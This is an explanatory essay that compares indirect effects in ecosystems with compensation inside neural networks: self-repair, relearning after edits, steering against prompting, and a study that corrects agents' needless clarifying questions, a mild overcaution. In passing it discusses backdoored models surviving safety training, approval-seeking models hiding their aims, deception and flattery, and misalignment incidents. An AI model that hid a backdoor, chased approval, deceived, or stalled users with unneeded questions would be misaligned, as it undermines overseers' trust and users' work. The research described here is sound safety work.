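cN₁ + 0.6N₂ + N₃ = r₃

The r on each line stands for how well the environment supports that species. Each species limits itself with strength 1. Species 2 competes with each of the others at 0.6, and species 1 and 3 compete with each other at c. Someone helps species 1 by raising r₁ by 1, and the three species settle at new numbers:

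| Competition between 1 and 3 (c) | Change in species 1 | Change in species 2 | Change in species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.87 | −1.58 | +0.76 |
| 0.36 | +1.56 | −0.94 | 0 |
| 0.4 | +1.57 | −0.88 | −0.10 |

Species 1 and 3 are competitors in every row, so helping species 1 ought to hurt species 3. But species 1 also holds down species 2, which is a competitor of species 3 as well. When c is 0.1, the relief from species 2 matters more than the extra competition from species 1, and species 3 gains. Solving the equations gives

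change in N₃ = (0.6 × 0.6 − c) / (0.28 + 0.72c − c²)

The denominator is positive for every c between 0 and 1, so the sign of the fraction depends on whether c is larger than 0.36, the product of the two links through species 2.

In matrix form the equations are AN = r, where A holds the interaction strengths. The long-run numbers are therefore N = A⁻¹r, and each entry of the inverse A⁻¹ adds up every path by which one species can affect another. When c is 0.1, the direct path from species 1 to species 3 contributes −0.1 and the path through species 2 contributes +0.36. Longer paths double back. For example, species 1 can affect species 2, which affects species 1 again, which affects species 3. The three-step paths add up to −0.073 and the four-step paths to +0.27, and the whole series comes to 0.76. (The series only settles down when competition is fairly weak, but the inverse gives the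 right answer either way.)

The paths also take different amounts of time. In the standard equations for competition, species 3 declines slightly at first, because species 1 grows before species 2 has had time to shrink. An ecologist who stopped observing then would conclude that the effect on species 3 is negative, when it is eventually positive.

### When nobody knows the strengths exactly

The example assumes exact interaction strengths, which field ecologists almost never have. If they knew only that c was between 0.1 and 0.9, species 3 might gain 0.76 or lose 4.6. If every value in that range were equally likely, species 3 would gain about a third of the time.

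The ecologist Peter Yodzis showed in 1988 that this is a general problem. When researchers know the direct interactions in an ecosystem only to within a factor of ten, they can't reliably tell which species will rise or fall in the long run after a press, or which interactions have the largest effects. Yodzis also warned that short-term observations of a press don't help estimate its long-term impact.

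One response is to calculate how likely each outcome is. *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions* does this for the effects of fish on plankton by combining experimental data with repeated simulations that vary the interaction strengths. Berlow et al. (2004) note that ecologists interested in predicting populations have often argued that knowing who eats whom, without knowing how strongly the species interact, reveals little about the effects of disturbing a species. The same caution applies to a diagram of a neural network that shows which parts connect but not how strongly.

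### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island*, people introduced cats to the island, which lies between New Zealand and Antarctica, in about 1820 and rabbits in 1878. From 1978, managers released the Myxoma virus, which kills rabbits, in most years. Cats were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year, and an eradication programme removed the cats between 1985 and 2000. The seabirds benefited quickly, and in 2000 grey petrels bred on the island for the first time in over 80 years.

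Then the rabbits multiplied and stripped much of the vegetation. *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, 2009) attributed this to the removal of the cats.

Dowding, Murphy and colleagues, in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, objected that the virus supply had faltered from 1999, as the last cats were disappearing, and that rabbits had flourished alongside cats for a century. Bergstrom and colleagues had estimated that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, but each breeding female had about 19 young in a season, so 2,000 females could produce nearly 40,000. Rabbit counts on the original survey plots in 2005 and 2006 were only about half those in 1978, before the virus arrived. Dowding and colleagues accepted that the loss of the cats might have contributed, along with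 the weaker virus programme, the climate and two decades of regrown vegetation for rabbits to eat.

In their reply, *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom and colleagues added to their analysis the number of rabbits that staff had shot with virus-soaked pellets each year. Removing the cats still accounted for about 20,000 extra rabbits on one set of counts and 40,000 on another. The virus had an effect they called small on the first set and no statistically significant effect on the second.

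"Small" is misleading here. Their model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the number of rabbits. On the first set of counts, the absence of cats adds 0.165, which multiplies the number of rabbits by about 1.46. Each pellet that hits a rabbit subtracts 0.00034, so 485 hits would cancel the effect of removing the cats, and staff made hundreds of hits in some years. Bergstrom and colleagues also treated the virus as nearly absent from 2003 onwards. That left only about two years with the virus and without cats, so the data can hardly separate the effect of losing the cats from the effect of losing the virus.

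There may be no single correct share for each cause. Rabbits with the disease go blind, which probably made them easier for cats to catch, so the virus and cats together may have killed more rabbits than the sum of what each would have killed alone.

By 2008 and 2009 the rabbits were declining again, even though there were no cats or new virus to control them, and both sides suggested that they might be running short of food. The eradication would therefore have seemed to have a different result in 2006 than in 2009.

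### Self-repair within a single run

Neural networks also respond to changes. Part of the response happens within a single run, when later layers react to a change in an earlier layer's output. Information flows only forwards through the layers, so there are no loops like those among the three competitors, but the direct and indirect paths can still have opposing effects.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of path in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts. They looked at the logit of the model's preferred next word, which is the word's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to that score. To find the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts, let all the later layers run as usual, and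 measured how far the score fell.

For most of the layers McGrath and colleagues disabled, the damage was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though later layers also lost input they may rely on. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer had been adding 2 points, for example, disabling it would lower the score by only 0.6, and anyone who looked only at the output would badly underestimate the layer's contribution.

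Earlier researchers had suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at individual attention heads on ordinary text of the kind the models had trained on. They defined self-repair as

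self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the head's contribution.

When an attention head is disabled, later parts of the model can make up some of the loss. This self-repair has been found in several families of models, but the amount varied from head to head and, for the same head, from word to word. Sometimes the later parts more than made up the loss, so the model did better with the head disabled. An average repair of 70% is therefore a poor guide to any one case. If someone made a change 3.3 times larger because only 30% of its effect remains on average, the effect would be 3.3 times too large on a prompt with no repair.

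### Repair without a backup

Some of this repair happens without any backup part taking over. The sum of layer outputs given for the residual stream left out a rescaling step, which divides the stream by a number S proportional to its length before the model scores each word. Disabling a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything else in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda show that, if nothing else responds,

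change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets nearly two-fifths of the 0.5 loss. Across many layers, this rescaling compensated for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication because the ratios vary so much.

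Repair can also happen because a later part stops counteracting the disabled one. Suppose an early part adds x to a score and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. If a researcher disables the early part, the later part stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3x. On the definition above, 70% of the loss has been repaired, although nothing has taken over the early part's job. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this kind of repair to small groups of neurons, which differed between prompts. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the words they examined.

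Another, more speculative explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream contains a draft answer and each layer reduces its remaining error. If one head fails to do a job, the signal that triggers the job is still in the stream, and a later head can act on it. The hypothesis fits a well-studied task where a model has to choose the right name, because the "backup" heads in that task do the same work as the main heads on other kinds of text. However, models don't seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that continue a repeated pattern, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

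Self-repair matters most to someone who wants to remove a behaviour by disabling the part that produces it. If a backup part takes over, they have to deal with both parts, as a geneticist does with a gene and its backup. If the repair comes from rescaling, there is no second part to find, and they have to adjust the size of the change instead.

### Layers that undo each other

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related effect in models with nothing disabled. In five of the seven families of open models they examined, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 in places. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average.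 GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the effect.

Training produces the effect. In the open model OLMo 7B, it was missing 5% of the way through training, had begun to appear by 21%, and grew stronger after that.

To check that the next layer was responding to the previous one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the previous layer's output up and down. The larger they made it, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. When they removed it entirely, the next layer in some cases wrote in the same direction, as if to replace it. (They caution that this extreme case may involve other self-repair.)

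The correction was also selective. For a small push in some direction, the next layer adds roughly λ times the push, where λ depends on the direction. A push of 1 is cancelled if λ = −1 and grows to 1.5 if λ = 0.5. Among the strongest components of a layer's output, values of λ clustered near −1 and near 0.5. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer computes several candidate features and the next layer, which can use more context, removes the wrong ones. In the number 1,808,202, for instance, a layer processing "202" might produce features for hundreds, thousands and millions. They did not test this explanation directly.

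If later layers partly cancel steering, that would help explain why it often takes such a strong push. Patrawala and colleagues cite work in which the push had to reach ten times the highest value a feature normally takes, and they report that the next layer's ability to correct begins to weaken once the earlier output is more than doubled. But they scaled a layer's own output, and a steering vector for politeness or refusal may point in a direction that the next layer hardly corrects. They propose using λ to find such directions. Comparing the results with ordinary steering, with side effects held equal, would be a good test of whether knowing the mechanism improves control.

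### Relearning after further training

Later layers can only weaken a change on each run, but further training can reverse it. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, disabled the top half, and then continued training on the same task. The table gives the models' scores on the whole task, where 1 is perfect, and includes a run with randomly chosen neurons disabled for comparison. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

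| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| Neurons disabled | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all its ability and regained almost all of it in two epochs of retraining. The last layer originally had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, but after retraining a layer nearer the middle did. The neurons that took on the concept tended to have responded to something similar already. One had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after retraining it responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well as to some of what it had responded to before. Lo and colleagues warn that this tendency is loose and varies a lot between neurons.

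The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Disabling random neurons hurt this model much more than disabling those most associated with place names, so the ranking did not identify the neurons the model most needed. The model was also retrained on a task that requires recognising places, which any capable model would learn to do. The experiment shows how quickly a concept can return when training rewards it, but not whether it would return if a developer edited a model and then trained it on something unrelated.

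A model with two weights shows why. Its output is

y = (w₁ + w₂)x

and training has taught it to output 2 when x is 1, with w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5. Someone deletes w₁, and the output falls to 0.5. If training resumes with w₁ held at zero, each step moves w₂ in proportion to the remaining error. With a step size that halves the error each time, the output goes from 0.5 to 1.25, 1.63 and 1.81, and soon the old behaviour is back with a different weight producing it.

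The size of each step is also proportional to x. If the later training examples all have x = 0, the weight never moves and the deletion lasts. In a large model each weight affects many behaviours, so unrelated training can still disturb an edit or bring back what it removed, but this effect is much weaker when no training example depends on the edited behaviour. This probably explains why safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour that Hubinger and colleagues planted in their model.

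How long a deletion lasts also depends on what remains in the model. If w₂ had been 0 instead of 0.5, the weights would have had to change more to recover what was deleted. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that edits to the lookup layers resisted retraining better than edits guided by causal tracing. Removing a fact would be harder still if many layers could store it, as Hase and colleagues suggested. In the LACUNA tests, knowing where the data were stored did not prevent every later leak.

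An edit's initial success is therefore weak evidence that it will survive further training. A developer who wants the change to last has to test it again after each round of training, including unrelated training, and be ready to redo the edit.

### Where networks differ from ecosystems

On Macquarie Island, the effect of removing the cats changed from year to year because the rabbits bred, ate the vegetation and may then have run short of food. A deployed network with fixed weights doesn't adapt between runs in this way. If later layers cancel 70% of a change on some prompt today, they will cancel 70% on the same prompt next year, so the correction only has to be worked out once. A long conversation is a partial exception, because the model reads its own earlier output and may react to text it wrote while being steered. That effect ends with the conversation unless the system stores the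 text and uses it again.

Researchers can also measure compensation in a network directly by disabling a layer, recording how every later layer changes, and then running the model again with the later layers held at their original values. Ecologists cannot rerun the island's history with the cats still there, or hold the vegetation fixed while the rabbits multiply.

Yodzis's uncertainty therefore takes a different form in a language model. For one prompt, a single backward pass gives the sign of the effect of any small change to the activations. But the sign may differ on the next prompt, as it did for the heads that Rushing and Nanda disabled. Unlike an ecologist, who has one ecosystem with unknown interaction strengths, a developer has exact strengths for every prompt but far more prompts than anyone can check.

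## What knowledge of a mechanism adds to prompting and retraining

Testing the weak form of the claim calls for a comparison with competent prompting and retraining, which need no explanation of the model.

### Five hundred concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison on the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts from a public list of labels for sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, they tested how well different methods could get the model to include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

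For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to use the concept. For retraining, Wu and colleagues used 72 sample answers per concept to fine-tune all the weights, train a LoRA adapter, or train a small adjustment to the activations (LoReFT). The steering methods added a vector to the activations, taken from a difference of means, a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder feature. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction on the examples to both detect and produce the concept.

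A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero. A model that talked about the Golden Gate Bridge regardless of the question would therefore score zero.

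| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting's average steering score was 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the other methods improved little or got worse on the larger model. The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering, much as Sadeghi and Becker's results would suggest. When Wu and colleagues picked the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, the detection AUROC rose to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

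The task favours prompting, because "mention this topic" is easy to put into an instruction and Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions. It also favours the autoencoders in one respect, because every concept came from an autoencoder feature's label. Wu and colleagues think poor labels account for part of the autoencoders' low score, since automatic labelling tends to describe individual words and miss abstract ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that many of the concepts are very fine-grained and the test prompts were sampled at random, not designed to test particular concepts.

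AxBench also tests only a modest kind of understanding. An autoencoder label describes what a feature seems to represent, and a difference of means doesn't provide even that description. None of the methods uses an account of how Gemma writes an answer step by step.

### How the ranking has changed

Choosing features better has made sparse autoencoders much more competitive with other steering methods. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), most of Gemma 2's features either respond to a concept in the text or push the model towards writing about it, and few do both. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the autoencoders' score on the larger Gemma 2 model. They outscored the other methods at one of the two layers tested and reached about 91% of the best method's score at the second.

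Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels instead. They matched features with the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is loose because AxBench tested it on 500 concepts, while these tags were simpler and chosen because they had a matching feature. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than it had in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, which makes it more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

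*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a steering method trained to imitate the changes a prompt makes to the activations. It beat prompting and several versions of LoRA on part of the benchmark, at one layer of each model. Its answers expressed the concept more strongly than prompted answers did, but on the smaller model they were noticeably less relevant to the question.

Retraining has improved too. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.914 for a tuned LoRA on the smaller model, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench. The new score is also higher than the 0.71 that prompting averaged in AxBench, although the two experiments may differ in other ways.

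The ranking depends heavily on how much work goes into each method, and the methods now at the top learn from examples or from prompts. Understanding did improve results with autoencoders, because a feature that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily cause the model to express it. Understanding can also save some trial and error. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap between a feature's direction and its neighbours partly predicts how hard someone must push the feature to get a given effect. Anyone can calculate this overlap from the autoencoder's weights before running the model. The correlation was at most about 0.55 in magnitude and weakened in deep layers. On Qwen3-8B, the overlap predicted only whether a feature could steer the model at all.

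### Judging explanations by intervention

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, argue that intervention should be a goal of interpretability and a test of whether an explanation is correct. They put several methods into one form so that they could test them in the same way. Each method turns a model's activations x into readable features z, and a second function turns features back into activations:

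z = f(x)

x′ = g(z′)

The researcher changes one entry of z to get z′, runs the model on x′, and checks whether the model's text changes as the feature's label implies. For example, raising a feature labelled "references to Paris" should make the model refer to Paris more often.

One of the methods, the logit lens, takes its features from the rows of the model's last weight matrix. Each feature therefore stands for a single word, and the method needs no training data. Bhalla and colleagues compared it with sparse autoencoders, probes and a trained variant called the tuned lens on four models with up to 8 billion weights. They used 210 prompts that leave room for almost any topic, such as the opening of a haiku. They meant this to be an easy test that would show the best the methods could do.

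The two lens methods worked best for simple, concrete topics. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned misleading correlations and that many of the autoencoder features were mislabelled. Successful interventions often made the text less coherent, and prompting worked better than any of the methods. The lenses' success may not extend to abstract behaviour, because a feature that stands for one word is a poor match for something like dishonesty.

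Intervening is a good way to catch a wrong label, but a correct explanation can fail the test too, as the cancelling equations for X, Y and Z showed. Changing a fact that the network represents but doesn't use will also have no effect, and someone trying to repair the network may need to know that the fact is unused.

### A localized edit against ordinary fine-tuning

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, found a case of this kind in AI agents, which are language models that take actions as well as write text. In each test, a model received a list of three items and a short request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and had to either act or ask one clarifying question. Depending on the list, the same wording either fitted only one item or was ambiguous.

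The researchers screened 13 model families and kept the five that responded to clear requests sometimes by asking a question and sometimes by acting. Four of the five asked needless questions on more than 80% of the clear requests, and Phi-4 did so on about a third. In place of a human supervisor, a simple rule with access to the right answers recorded each needless question and supplied the correct action. Two people, one of them an author, judged samples of the cases and nearly always agreed with the rule.

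Zavattari and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a model was about to ask a question. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction at one layer turned 72 to 100% of needless questions into actions in every model family. The researchers tested random directions only with a weaker kind of push, and these had almost no effect. With the same weaker push, the probe's direction worked in 12 to 20% of cases in four families and 75% in Phi-4.

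A second probe read whether the model represented the request as ambiguous. In four families, the model represented the request as clear and asked a needless question anyway. In the two families where the researchers tried it, pushing this representation further towards "clear" removed at most one needless question in more than 70. Training these models to recognise ambiguity would have targeted something that already worked. In Phi-4, by contrast, needless questions came with uncertainty in the activations.

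The researchers combined the two probes on Qwen2.5 3B, steering only when the request seemed clear and the model was about to ask. Failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16 in three runs of 200 cases. An instruction not to ask unnecessary questions made the supervisor step in more often in all three runs, but they tried only one short instruction, and a more careful prompt might have done better.

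They then tried to put the correction into the weights. For each model, they trained two LoRA adapters on the same corrected examples. One could change only the layers around the place where pushing had worked, and the other could change every layer. Before looking at the results, they wrote down in their own notes what an edit had to do to pass:

- halve the number of times the supervisor had to step in
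- halve the supervisor's burden, a score that also counts the time spent watching
- lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions
- lose no more than 5 points on a test of general ability

They calculated the burden as

B = (W + 2I) / N

where N is the number of cases, W the number the supervisor watched and I the number of those in which it stepped in.

| Model family | Runs passed by the localized edit | Runs passed by the edit to all layers |
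|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 (lost 11 to 14 legitimate questions) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1 (never asked again) | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0 of 3 (lost 12 to 15 legitimate questions) | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0 of 3 (lost 51 to 92 legitimate questions) | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On Qwen, the localized edit trained 3.3 million weights and the edit to all layers trained 15 million. Their burden scores were close (0.225 and 0.205), but the edit to all layers lost more legitimate questions. It also made Qwen repeat questions the user had already answered in 9 to 15% of cases. On this model, knowing where the decision formed led to a clearly better edit. But across all five model families, the localized edit passed 4 of 13 runs and the edit to all layers passed 9.

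Phi-4's failures resulted partly from the scoring. In its first run, the supervisor watched 61 of 200 cases and stepped in 10 times, so the burden was (61 + 2 × 10) / 200 = 0.405. The localized edit reduced total failures from 28 to 10, but the supervisor kept watching nearly as often, and the burden fell by only 28%.

### Two rules that failed

Zavattari and colleagues wanted to predict, before any training, which models would suit a localized edit. In Qwen and Gemma, they had compared the direction for asking with a "style" direction, the difference between the model's activations when told always to ask and when told never to ask. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12 in Qwen, where the localized edit worked, and 0.52 in Gemma, where it failed. So they first proposed that a localized edit works when the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

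OLMo 3 had the lowest cosine, 0.07, so the rule predicted success. The localized edit failed in all three runs, while the edit to all layers passed in all three.

OLMo's decision formed about halfway through the network, much earlier than Qwen's. The researchers suggested that the later layers had more opportunity to absorb the edit, and wrote a second rule, based on depth, that predicted failure for models whose decision formed that early. Mistral Nemo failed, as both rules predicted. For Phi-4, the angle rule predicted that the localized edit would pass, and the depth rule predicted that it would lose too many legitimate questions. In the first run the edit lost 9, within the limit of 10, but missed the target for burden, so both rules were wrong. The researchers had decided beforehand when to stop adjusting their rules, and did not try a third.

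OLMo 3's result is strong evidence against the angle rule. The evidence against the depth rule is weaker, because Phi-4's first run was one lost question from the limit. In one later run Phi-4 lost 11 questions, as the depth rule predicted, and in another it passed everything, as the angle rule predicted.

The tests were simple and the rule-based supervisor was artificial, so the balance between the two kinds of edit may differ for real agents. But the researchers knew where each decision formed, what the model represented about the request and how the relevant directions were related. This knowledge let them find a good runtime correction for Qwen and rule out a mistaken repair in four families, but it didn't let them predict which weight edit would do less harm.

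Another fault in the same study could be fixed without looking inside the models. In 45 to 67% of cases across three models, the agents asked a question, received an answer and asked again. The prompt for the second step had left out the agent's own first question. When the researchers included it, the fault disappeared in both models they tested with the new prompt.

### A cue that the examples could not separate

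Retraining can't remove a fault if the training examples don't show that it is a fault. In an extreme case from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the answer perfectly.

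A classifier with two weights shows the difficulty. Let p be +1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor, and let g be +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The classifier answers "nurse" when

s = ap + bg

is positive. In the training data p always equals g, so s = (a + b)p, and the examples say nothing about how to divide the sum between a and b. A classifier with a = 0.3 and b = 0.7 fits them exactly as well as one with a = 1 and b = 0. But for a male nurse it gives 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and answers "professor". More training on the same examples won't help, because the classifier already gets them right. Someone who knows that b carries gender can set it to zero, which gives 0.3 for the male nurse. Further training can then raise a to 1.

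Marks and colleagues did the equivalent in a real model, using a method they call SHIFT. They calculated that the classifier's accuracy depended on 67 sparse autoencoder features. For each feature, they read the texts that activated it most strongly and looked at the words it promoted. They disabled the 55 features they judged irrelevant to the task, including some that promoted language associated with women.

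The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column gives the share of cases in which the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier ignored gender.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst of the four groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features disabled | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features disabled, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
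| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data, even though the repair used no biographies of male nurses or female professors. Retraining didn't bring the gender cue back, unlike the place-name neurons that Lo and colleagues disabled.

The procedure depended on knowing what the features represented. When Marks and colleagues tried it with individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them, and gave up. When they instead used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to disable, the classifier's answers still matched gender 73.2% of the time.

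Someone who already suspected that the classifier relied on gender could have collected biographies of male nurses and retrained it, which works at least as well. SHIFT is more useful when nobody has guessed the cue or when nobody can collect the missing examples. Its success also depended on a cue that people could easily recognise and a list of features short enough to read. A behaviour in a large model may involve far more features, with much vaguer meanings.

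### Where examples and tests run out

Retraining is a very strong alternative to using knowledge of a mechanism when people can measure the fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten common failures to fix, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods and data and used scores on public safety benchmarks as feedback. All ten failures became less common, while general ability stayed largely intact. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not trained against and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of what it calls the deception safety gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

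Chen and colleagues describe these fixes as post-training. An agent can devise and score such fixes without knowing how the model produces a failure. Some of the methods may have used a model's internals, but the task didn't require it. The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), presents these failures as a good test case because many already have public benchmarks.

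Medical triage also belongs in this group. Basu and colleagues had physicians' labels for every hazard, so they could have retrained the model on them instead of steering it.

SHIFT covers a different situation, in which nobody can give examples that show the fault. Marks and colleagues describe a worrying case in which people reward a model for answers they approve of. If they approve of the good answers, a model that tries to behave well and one that tries to win approval produce the same training data, so people can't use that data to tell them apart. The difference would show up only in a case where the two aims conflict, and perhaps nobody could recognise such a case in time to label it. An explanation of what the model responds to might show which aim it has, although SHIFT has not yet done this for anything as complicated as an aim.

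Knowledge of a mechanism can also help when tests miss a fault. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, for example, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Developers usually improve testing this way, but they can do so only after someone has seen the fault. Examining a model's internals could in principle reveal a problem that no test prompt has triggered. The incidents are evidence that better detection methods are needed, but they do not show that interpretability would have detected these faults.

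Explanations can also help people foresee side effects by suggesting what to check when they compare an edited model with the original. Zavattari and colleagues caught Qwen's lost questions because they had decided in advance to count them. In Gemma, they found that 19 of the 50 autoencoder features most closely tied to asking were also among the 50 most closely tied to style, whereas unrelated sets would share about 0.15 on average. Someone who knew this would check whether an edit to asking had also changed the model's style. Knowing what to check still doesn't let people predict what an edit will do, and the failure of the two rules shows how hard that is.

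According to Barez and colleagues, it is still an open question when mechanistic understanding is necessary. Most of the evidence so far comes from small models and tasks that researchers designed to be easy to study.

### Whether control is the right standard

Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible and test it against ordinary methods. They object to "grading on a curve", or comparing interpretability methods only with one another. Their reason is partly scientific, since an explanation that leads to a working application is less likely to be an artefact of the method that produced it. They therefore ask how precisely a study specifies an action and how well it shows that the action works.

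Research on neural networks can be useful without steering or editing a network's mechanism. One group of researchers traced which demonstrations helped or harmed a robot's training, and matched the best results with 33% of the data. Another group extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters.

Nanda defends judging methods by proxy tasks. Orgad and colleagues count him among those who see safety as the only goal that matters for the field, while they also include better performance. On Nanda's pragmatic view, AxBench is a reason to use prompting for simple requests and save interpretability for problems like the hidden cue, where the ordinary methods lack the information they need.

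Others expect little from the field. Orgad and colleagues concede that model builders want decisive evidence that interpretability methods beat the alternatives with little extra effort, and that many lines of research lack it. They also cite a 2024 analysis by Marius Mosbach and colleagues, which found that most citations of interpretability papers don't credit them with a change in training, design or evaluation. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin suggested building models that people can understand from the start instead of trying to explain finished black boxes. Barez and colleagues include opportunity cost among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, since the same money and effort could go to other safety work.

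These objections are serious, but judging an explanation only by whether it lets us control a network can mislead. A gradient search can control a network without explaining anything, and Zavattari and colleagues learned something true and useful when they changed a model's representation of ambiguity and its behaviour stayed the same.

In a 2025 essay, David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks, defended research that seeks understanding for its own sake. He argued that researchers should follow their curiosity because nobody can yet tell which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept that some research should be exploratory, and their own examples give Bau some support. Researchers studying transformers found induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Older alternatives to the transformer lacked them, and according to Orgad and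 colleagues this directly influenced the design of Mamba, a newer alternative. The finding thus helped people build a different network, although nobody had needed it to repair an existing one. A few such successes can't show how often curiosity-driven research is useful, since nobody lists the discoveries that led nowhere.
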